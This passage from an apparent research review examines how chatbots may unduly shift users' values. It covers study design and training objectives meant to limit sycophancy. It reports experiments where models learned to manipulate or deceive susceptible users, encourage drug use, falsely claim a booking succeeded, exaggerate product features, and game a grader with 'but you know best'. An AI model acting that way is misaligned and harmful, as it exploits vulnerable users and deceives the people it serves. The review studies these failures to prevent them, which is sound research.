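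Researchers can also look for groups of users who respond differently, such as lonely people or people going through a breakup. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) warns that an average can hide harm to one group, but also that poorly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings. Researchers should therefore name a few groups in the preregistration and recruit enough people in each.

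### How many people the study needs

A lasting effect is likely to be smaller than the short-term shifts of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations that Rahman and colleagues found, so the study should be able to detect a Cohen's d of 0.2. On their measure of personal focus, that is about 0.17 points. For a comparison of two groups,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For d = 0.2, the result is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392.

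Measuring people's values at the start reduces the required sample size, because those values explain much of the variation in their later values. If earlier and later scores have a correlation of r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r². At r = 0.7, this is 0.51, so 200 people per group are enough. If 20% drop out, the study has to start with 200 / 0.8 = 250 per group.

The correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Lake and colleagues found two-year correlations of 0.42 to 0.75 for single values, with an average of 0.55. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* found correlations mostly between about 0.4 and 0.7 for broader groups of values between waves of a long-running German survey. Six months is much shorter, and broad groups are easier to measure than single values, so 0.7 is reasonable for the main outcome but not for all nineteen values.

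| Assumptions for d = 0.2 | People per group |
|---|---|
| No measurement at the start | 392 |
| Starting values correlated at 0.7 with later ones | 200 |
| The same, with 20% dropout | 250 |
| Correlation of 0.55, with 20% dropout | 342 |
| Correlation of 0.7, 20% dropout, and AI advice used by 80% of the AI group and 20% of controls | 694 |

The last row shows what happens when some people don't stick to their groups. If the share of people using AI advice differs by only 60 percentage points between the groups, an effect of 0.2 among people who use it shrinks to a difference of about 0.12 between the groups. The study then needs nearly three times as many participants (1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8).

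Dropout can also bias the results. Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10% of participants in five days, while only 45% of the people in Lake and colleagues' first survey completed the values questionnaire a year later. Those who stayed to the end had initially rated dependability, caring and security higher, and achievement, power and stimulation lower, than those who left. If AI advice made some people more focused on achievement and they lost interest in surveys, researchers would miss that change. Researchers should therefore compare the people who leave each group and offer them a short final questionnaire.

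### Testing whether a change is undue

Finding a change in values does not show that the influence was undue. A study can combine the endorsement and transparency tests by telling participants about the influence, waiting, and then asking whether they still endorse the change.

After the six-month survey, the researchers would show each participant which considerations the chatbot had raised most often in their conversations and which it had left out. The student might learn that it mentioned her own needs in forty replies and her parents' needs in six, and then read the strongest arguments it had omitted. A general warning about bias would not be enough, since such warnings failed to protect users of biased writing assistants.

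Two weeks later, participants would complete the values questionnaire again and say whether they stood by the weight they now gave each value. The delay would give them time to talk to other people and get over any embarrassment. Li and colleagues also suggest asking, for example, whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered meaningful alternatives, and could decline or revise the recommendation.

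A randomly chosen half of the AI group should receive the disclosure before the second questionnaire, and the rest should receive it afterward. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether the disclosure weakened a value change or the change faded on its own. People may also reject a change just because they dislike the idea that a machine influenced them. If the study has a group with human advisers, researchers can give half of its participants an equivalent summary and see whether they reject their advisers' influence as readily.

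The researchers should not tell participants how much the chatbot changed their values, because the study can't measure this for any one person. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.84, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, and a correlation of 0.7 between surveys, one person's score typically changes by about 0.65 points between surveys even without any AI. A participant whose score rose by 0.6 might have had the same rise in the control group.

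If people's values move back once they see what the chatbot left out, that is good evidence that the influence depended on their not noticing the omission. If the change remains and they endorse it, the influence may still have been undue, because it could also have produced the endorsement. Researchers would then have to examine how the change happened, including whether people had heard the other side from anyone else.

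### Enrolling people in distress

Excluding distressed people would make the study safer but leave out the users we are most concerned about. Including them is easier to justify if the study adds little to the risks they already face. Researchers should not create distress or assign anyone to a chatbot that they expect to be worse than the ones people already use. Every participant, including those in the control group, should have access to human help.

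Distress may weaken the judgement a person needs to give consent. People who enrol before a crisis can decide while calm whether to continue during one, and the researchers can ask them again when it happens. Hiding the purpose of the study is harder to defend over six months than over half an hour. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants that the study examines how advice affects people's goals and opinions, but not tell them which changes the researchers expect.

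The trial by Akbulut and colleagues used some of these safeguards. An internal ethics board reviewed it, and all participants, including those who left early, received an explanation afterwards and could have their data deleted. The researchers read conversations from a two-day pilot with 119 people, found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content, and changed its instructions before the main trial. Researchers studying distressed people should run a similar pilot and keep checking conversations throughout the study.

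Researchers should also write stopping rules before the study begins. If a participant shows signs of suicidal thoughts or violence at home, a clinician should call them and can take them off the chatbot without ending their access to help. An independent committee should compare the groups at set times and stop the whole trial if, for example, depression is clearly getting worse in one of them. Each extra look at the data makes a chance result more likely, so the committee should require very strong evidence to stop early because the chatbot seems beneficial, but less if it seems harmful.

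A change in values should not by itself stop the trial, because people may have good reasons for it. But a sharp rise in the number of participants cutting off their families would justify a closer look at the conversations.

Partners and friends should also consent before researchers ask them about a participant, and the participant should agree to each contact. If there is any sign of abuse, researchers should not contact the partner, because even a questionnaire could reveal that the participant has been seeking advice.

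### What conversation logs could add

With participants' consent, researchers could use chat logs to track how often each participant asked for advice, what it was about, which considerations the replies stressed, and whether the participant or the chatbot was first to mention a value.

Chat logs can't replace the questionnaires. The control group doesn't talk to the assigned chatbot, so a measure based on those conversations can't be used to compare the groups. Rating transcripts can identify what could influence someone, but it can't show whether it did. Some researchers use models to estimate psychological traits from what people write, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that without proper validation these scores are only weak, context-dependent approximations. For example, someone who writes to a chatbot mostly about work may seem to care about little except achievement.

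A company could also run a larger version of the study at low cost by randomly varying the chatbot's instructions among users who agree to take part and fill in occasional surveys. This version could include enough people to detect changes in opposite directions, but it would compare one kind of AI advice with another, so researchers would still need a group that doesn't use AI.

Such a study would collect very private information, some of it about people who never agreed to take part. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, storing it securely and keeping it for a limited time. Researchers don't need to see the conversations to answer most of these questions. Software could count how often replies raise each consideration and send researchers only the counts. The text would stay with the participant, who would need it only for the disclosure at the end.

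## Training objectives that encourage or limit undue influence

Suppose such a study found that a chatbot had changed its users' values. Its developer would still have to find out what in the training caused the change and what to reward instead. Many researchers suspect approval. Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions to their answers, and someone who has just read that she was right will often react well. The argument that this leads to undue influence has five steps:

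1. People tend to approve of answers that validate them.
2. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of.
3. Chatbots therefore learn to validate people more than the case warrants.
4. Validation shifts people's judgement, especially if they are distressed or trust the chatbot.
5. Training on approval therefore encourages undue influence.

### Whether people approve of validation

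Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a larger share of thumbs up than conversations overall, whether the risk was of false beliefs, value judgements that were not the user's own, or delegated actions. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so more generous ratings for subjects such as relationship advice don't fully explain it.

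The ratings were different when a conversation contained signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs up was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or made a value judgement that was not their own. The researchers identified the latter cases partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected. Developers can use thumbs-down ratings to find messages that users regret sending, but not false beliefs that users haven't recognized as false.

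These ratings are only indirect evidence that people like validation. Each one covers a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same user would have rated a different reply. Someone who asks for a verdict may be pleased with any firm answer, even that she was unfair to her partner. A more direct test is the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which just over half of participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot to two alternatives.

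### What a preference model rewards

Developers train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but much of the reward comes from preference models, which may have been trained on the judgments of more careful raters. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, for example by asking it what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to lead to a disempowering reply, meaning one that takes over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers drew several of these replies at random, picked the one the preference model scored highest, and repeated this with larger draws. This imitates the effect of training harder on the preference model's scores. If the preference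 model favoured disempowering replies, they would make up a larger share of the picked replies as the draws grew.

The share of disempowering replies hardly changed in either direction. This weakens the argument, because the preference model did not favor such replies as strongly as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest. But it did not discourage them either, even though Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness. The test used artificial conversations and only one company's preference model. The grader that identified disempowering replies was also unreliable, since it sometimes rated similar replies differently and sometimes rated identical advice as acceptable only because the chatbot had added something like "but you know best".

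### The flattering GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a chatbot becoming more sycophantic after a change in its rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

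OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not measure sycophancy, and they did not catch the problem. The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. Two days after completing the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began withdrawing the update. By then ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

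The episode supports the third step of the argument, that training on approval makes chatbots more sycophantic. It can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because the update also changed other things, including how ChatGPT used its memory of users. OpenAI's account also suggests that other rewards can limit this effect if developers give them enough weight. The account describes the model's replies, but not how they affected users.

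### Training for warmth

Training can make a chatbot more sycophantic even when it doesn't reward users' approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic. The instructions for making replies warmer asked for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the style of a trusted friend, but required the core content and every factual detail to stay the same. The models still became less reliable, so learning a warmer tone seems to have affected what they told people.

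This result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that making sycophantic replies less warm did not significantly reduce their effect on people's judgement, but the two are compatible. Tone may have little effect on the reader, but training a model to adopt a warm tone can change the content of its advice. A developer who wants a kind chatbot for people in distress has to check that it will still disagree with them.

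### Models that learned to target susceptible users

Training a chatbot on user ratings may not stop it from encouraging harmful behavior, even when nearly all users disapprove. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs up and down from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so with those users and to behave properly with everyone else.

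This happens because a chatbot that treats everyone alike can please at most 98 of 100 users, by discouraging drug use. If it can tell from the conversation who the other two are, it can please all 100. In the experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers found that the effect did not depend on this hint.

This is closer to undue influence than general flattery is, because the chatbot behaves differently with the people who are easiest to exploit. It is also hard to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Written reasoning was more revealing. Another model, trained with 10% susceptible users, almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, but its reasoning quite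 often also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their supposed benefit.

Two common safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harmful replies, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a setting where users wanted to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, the unfiltered model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, while the filtered model learned to talk users out of the trip.

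The experiment used models that are now more than two years old and simulated users, so it shows what this kind of training can produce but not how current products behave. Williams and colleagues also note that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. The risk is therefore greatest when a company trains on its own users' reactions, as OpenAI did in 2025, and when the chatbot knows a lot about each user.

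### From validation to undue influence

The evidence is mixed for the fourth step, that validation shifts people's judgement. Sycophantic replies left people more certain they had been right than critical replies did, but they did not make people blame the other person more than neutral replies did. No one has tested whether distress strengthens the effect.

Influence that causes a large shift in judgement is undue only if it also takes advantage of trust, dependence or weakened judgement, and a rating contains no information about that. The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the fifth step. Training on approval tends to make chatbots more validating, and in simulations it can teach them to exploit susceptible users. How often the validation in current products amounts to undue influence is unknown.

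### When advice changes the values that score it

Approval would be a problem even if nobody liked flattery, because advice can change the person who rates it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what follows from this. Developers usually assume that a person's preferences are fixed, so that one function, R, can score everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the score also depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. There are then at least two ways to score a pair of conversations:

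total by current values = R(first reply, θ at the first reply) + R(second reply, θ at the second reply)

total by original values = R(first reply, θ at the first reply) + R(second reply, θ at the first reply)

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot about her partner twice, a month apart, and rates each reply out of 10. If the replies are balanced, she gives both a 6. If they affirm her wish for independence, she also gives the first a 6, but that reply leads her to value independence more, so she gives the second a 9. By her original values, she would have given the second reply only a 3.

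| | First reply | Second reply, by her current values | Second reply, by her original values | Total by current values | Total by original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced advice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Affirming advice | 6 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 9 |

A chatbot trained to maximise a user's total ratings, each based on her values at the time, will choose affirming advice, which scores 15 against 12 for balanced advice. Under her original values, balanced advice scores 12 and affirming advice scores 9. The chatbot can end up changing her values without being instructed to, if it learns that people who have had affirming advice give higher ratings later.

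We can't tell from the numbers which total is right. If her partner is controlling her, her original values may partly be his work, and the change may be an improvement. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an AI system that can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a change he would object to at first and approve of later. A different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so we can't identify the legitimate changes through mathematics alone.

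Training the chatbot to consider only the next rating removes some incentives to influence people, but not all. It removes the incentive in the woman's case, because both first replies score 6. In Bob's case, influence loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so it raises the total only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces trust later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Flattery may often work the same way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

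They also compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every person the user might become would prefer the action to inaction. For a woman considering a breakup, this rules out almost any advice, because the person she would become if she stayed may disagree about it with the person she would become if she left. Another objective uses a single set of values that someone has judged to be correct, so someone other than the user may end up choosing her values.

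### Fixing the original values

Scoring every reply by the values a person held at the start removes the chatbot's direct incentive to change those values, but the chatbot may also resist changes the person would welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thinking. The chatbot encourages these patterns even if he would have come to question them on his own. Similarly, a chatbot that held the student to the values she had when she first asked about her family would keep arguing for them after she had changed her mind.

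Training a chatbot to serve a user's original values does not even reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one, he hates it. A chatbot that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet, which changes what he wants, and then keep him writing poetry however miserable he is. Thought experiments like this show that the objective can fail, but not how often it would.

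### Penalising value change

A developer could instead score advice by the user's current values and subtract a penalty for changing them. In the woman's case, affirming advice leads 15 to 12, so its penalty would have to exceed 3 to reverse the choice.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a version of this idea on simulated users of a content recommender. They measured preference shift as the difference between the recommendations' value to the changed user and their value under baseline preferences. For the woman, with her original values as the baseline, the difference is 15 − 9 = 6. If the penalty is this difference multiplied by a weight, balanced advice scores higher whenever the weight is above one half.

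The researchers compared a system trained only for long-term engagement with one that also had to perform well when judged by two baselines. These were the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if the system had shown them random content.

| Average total score of the recommendations | Trained for engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By users' current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
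| By their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences they would have had with random content | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but engagement fell by about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulating preferences, and they warn that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

A baseline would be harder to find for a chatbot than for a recommender. Random content is a rough substitute for having no recommender, but random replies to a question about a breakup would be useless. A better baseline is how the values of similar people develop without AI advice, but this requires a control group, and nobody has yet followed one for long enough. A blanket penalty would also apply to good influence, such as helping a man learn to consider his wife's point of view. Questionnaires are too imprecise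 to tell whether one person's values have changed, so a developer would have to apply the penalty to averages across many users.

### Removing the incentive but not the effect

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to avoid deciding which values are good. It treats a person's preferences as a "delicate" part of the world, one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The system gets credit for the results of its actions, except those it achieves by changing the person's preferences.

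To do this, the developer draws a diagram of cause and effect. In one path, the chatbot's reply might lead to a better-informed decision and then to a higher rating. In another, the reply changes the user's values, and that leads to a higher rating. Training then counts only the first path, by scoring each reply as if the user's values had developed the way they would have after some default reply. If the default is balanced advice, the woman's values stay as they were, the second affirming reply scores 3, and balanced advice scores higher, 12 to 9.

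This gives the same result as using her original values, but only because balanced advice would not have changed them. If she would have come to value independence somewhat more anyway, and would then have given the second affirming reply a 5, the reply would count as 5. The method therefore allows for growth that would have happened without the chatbot's influence, but gives no credit for helping someone grow further.

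Farquhar and colleagues stress that the chatbot could still change people's values as a side effect. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people hear from many sides, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who discusses her marriage only with a chatbot. The "thinking partners" tested by Rahman and colleagues were told not to favour any values and still briefly shifted people's priorities, so removing the incentive to influence people may not be enough.

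This approach is also hard to apply in practice because experiments can separate the two paths for a single step, but generally not over a longer series. To train a chatbot this way for a year of conversations, a developer would need a trustworthy model of how people's values change, and no such model exists.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Another remedy is to ask people to rate advice after they have seen how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that helped people choose products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the features of three products, while the simulated customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a true score of 0, and one who bought something that did not meet their requirement got −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the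 price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

When the researchers trained a model on ratings given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate, telling one customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one when none did. When customers instead rated the chatbot after seeing a simulated outcome of their choice, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the screens was 8K.

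A language model predicted the outcomes, so nobody had to make a bad purchase to produce them. Even an imperfect prediction helps, because the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by giving the customer false hopes. Although the researchers trained the models only on shopping, those trained with hindsight did better than conventionally trained ones on tests that covered truthfulness and sycophancy. In an online study with real people, hindsight training improved both their choices and their satisfaction.

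This is stronger evidence than exists for most other remedies, but it comes from shopping, where the customer's requirement stays the same and a television either has an 8K screen or it doesn't. If the woman rates the advice a year after leaving her partner, she will judge it by the values she has then, which the advice may have helped to form. Carroll and colleagues warn that an objective based on people's final evaluations can let a system influence them without restriction. Rating advice in hindsight therefore protects people from false expectations, such as the woman's belief that her partner will never change, but not from advice that changes what they want.

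### Rewards for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's silence means anything. The most comforting answer is that the other person is probably busy. No single answer is wrong, but weeks of them can keep the user from accepting that the other person is probably not interested. Ratings of single answers won't penalise this cumulative effect.

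Researchers have suggested three kinds of reward. The one that takes the fewest resources scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective or keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Another, which takes more resources, uses a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user. The third takes the most resources because it involves following up with users and rewarding the conversations that left them with less regret or more clarity.

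The follow-ups would need many participants, because so much else affects how someone's life goes. Suppose one style of advice improves well-being by a Cohen's d of 0.1 compared with another. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would compare only those two styles. The follow-ups would also collect sensitive information. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection and call for voluntary, minimal and privacy-preserving measurement. They add that companies already train on measures such as engagement, which affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

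A more basic objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as well-being. The proposal would let users choose among a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This resembles Mitchell's advice that counsellors declare their convictions and obtain consent. But the people who most want validation may never choose the coach, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels can still steer people.

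A well-being reward might not protect values either. If the student is happier after a year of one-sided advice about her family, the model will be rewarded for that advice. The proposal is also untested, since the paper argues for such a mode but does not build one.

### Written principles and developers' policies

Developers can also write principles for how a chatbot should treat people's autonomy and their reliance on it, then train it to follow them. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now often generate training examples from written principles like these. Training on principles has an advantage over training on approval, because a principle can rule out a reply that everyone likes.

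In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to be sycophantic or encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Anthropic treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, but this endorsement test can fail when influence is thorough enough to change what the person would endorse. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and already did when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A written principle is therefore not enough if other rewards outweigh it or nobody tests whether the model follows it.

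How well principles work also depends on the model that grades replies against them. Williams and colleagues gave the judging model a list of principles in one of their filters, and that filter was not clearly better than the alternatives. The grader that Sharma and colleagues used could rate a reply favorably just because it ended by saying that the user knows best. A chatbot trained on such grades could learn to add the phrase without changing the slant of its advice.

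After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even if users liked the new version. In 2026 it reported that its models gave safe responses more often in its own tests on difficult long conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Those tests don't cover ordinary relationship advice. In 2026, Klem and Peters used the ELEPHANT test and found high rates of sycophancy in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google DeepMind has tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, but not in conversations about personal problems.

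### Better replies and protected users

Most of these results describe what models write. A developer who halves the rate of flattering replies has improved the model's behaviour, but users are better protected only if this changes their decisions, judgements, values or relationships. Higher test scores also do not guarantee better behaviour. The safety training that Williams and colleagues tried raised a model's scores, but the model still encouraged susceptible users to take drugs.

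The online study by Liang and colleagues comes closest to showing that training can protect people from undue influence. It found that a change in training led real people to make better choices, although only in simple consumer decisions. For personal advice, trials of sycophantic chatbots suggest indirectly that less flattery would make people somewhat less inclined to take their problems to a chatbot instead of friends and family. But the researchers changed the chatbots' instructions or edited their replies, and retraining a model might have different effects. No developer appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns people to a model from before or after a change in training and then measures their values.

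Such a trial might well find that one remedy protects some outcomes but not others. Training a model against flattery could make the woman less certain she was right about the quarrel and more likely to ring her sister. It would not necessarily prevent a shift in her value priorities, since even the "thinking partners" caused such a shift.
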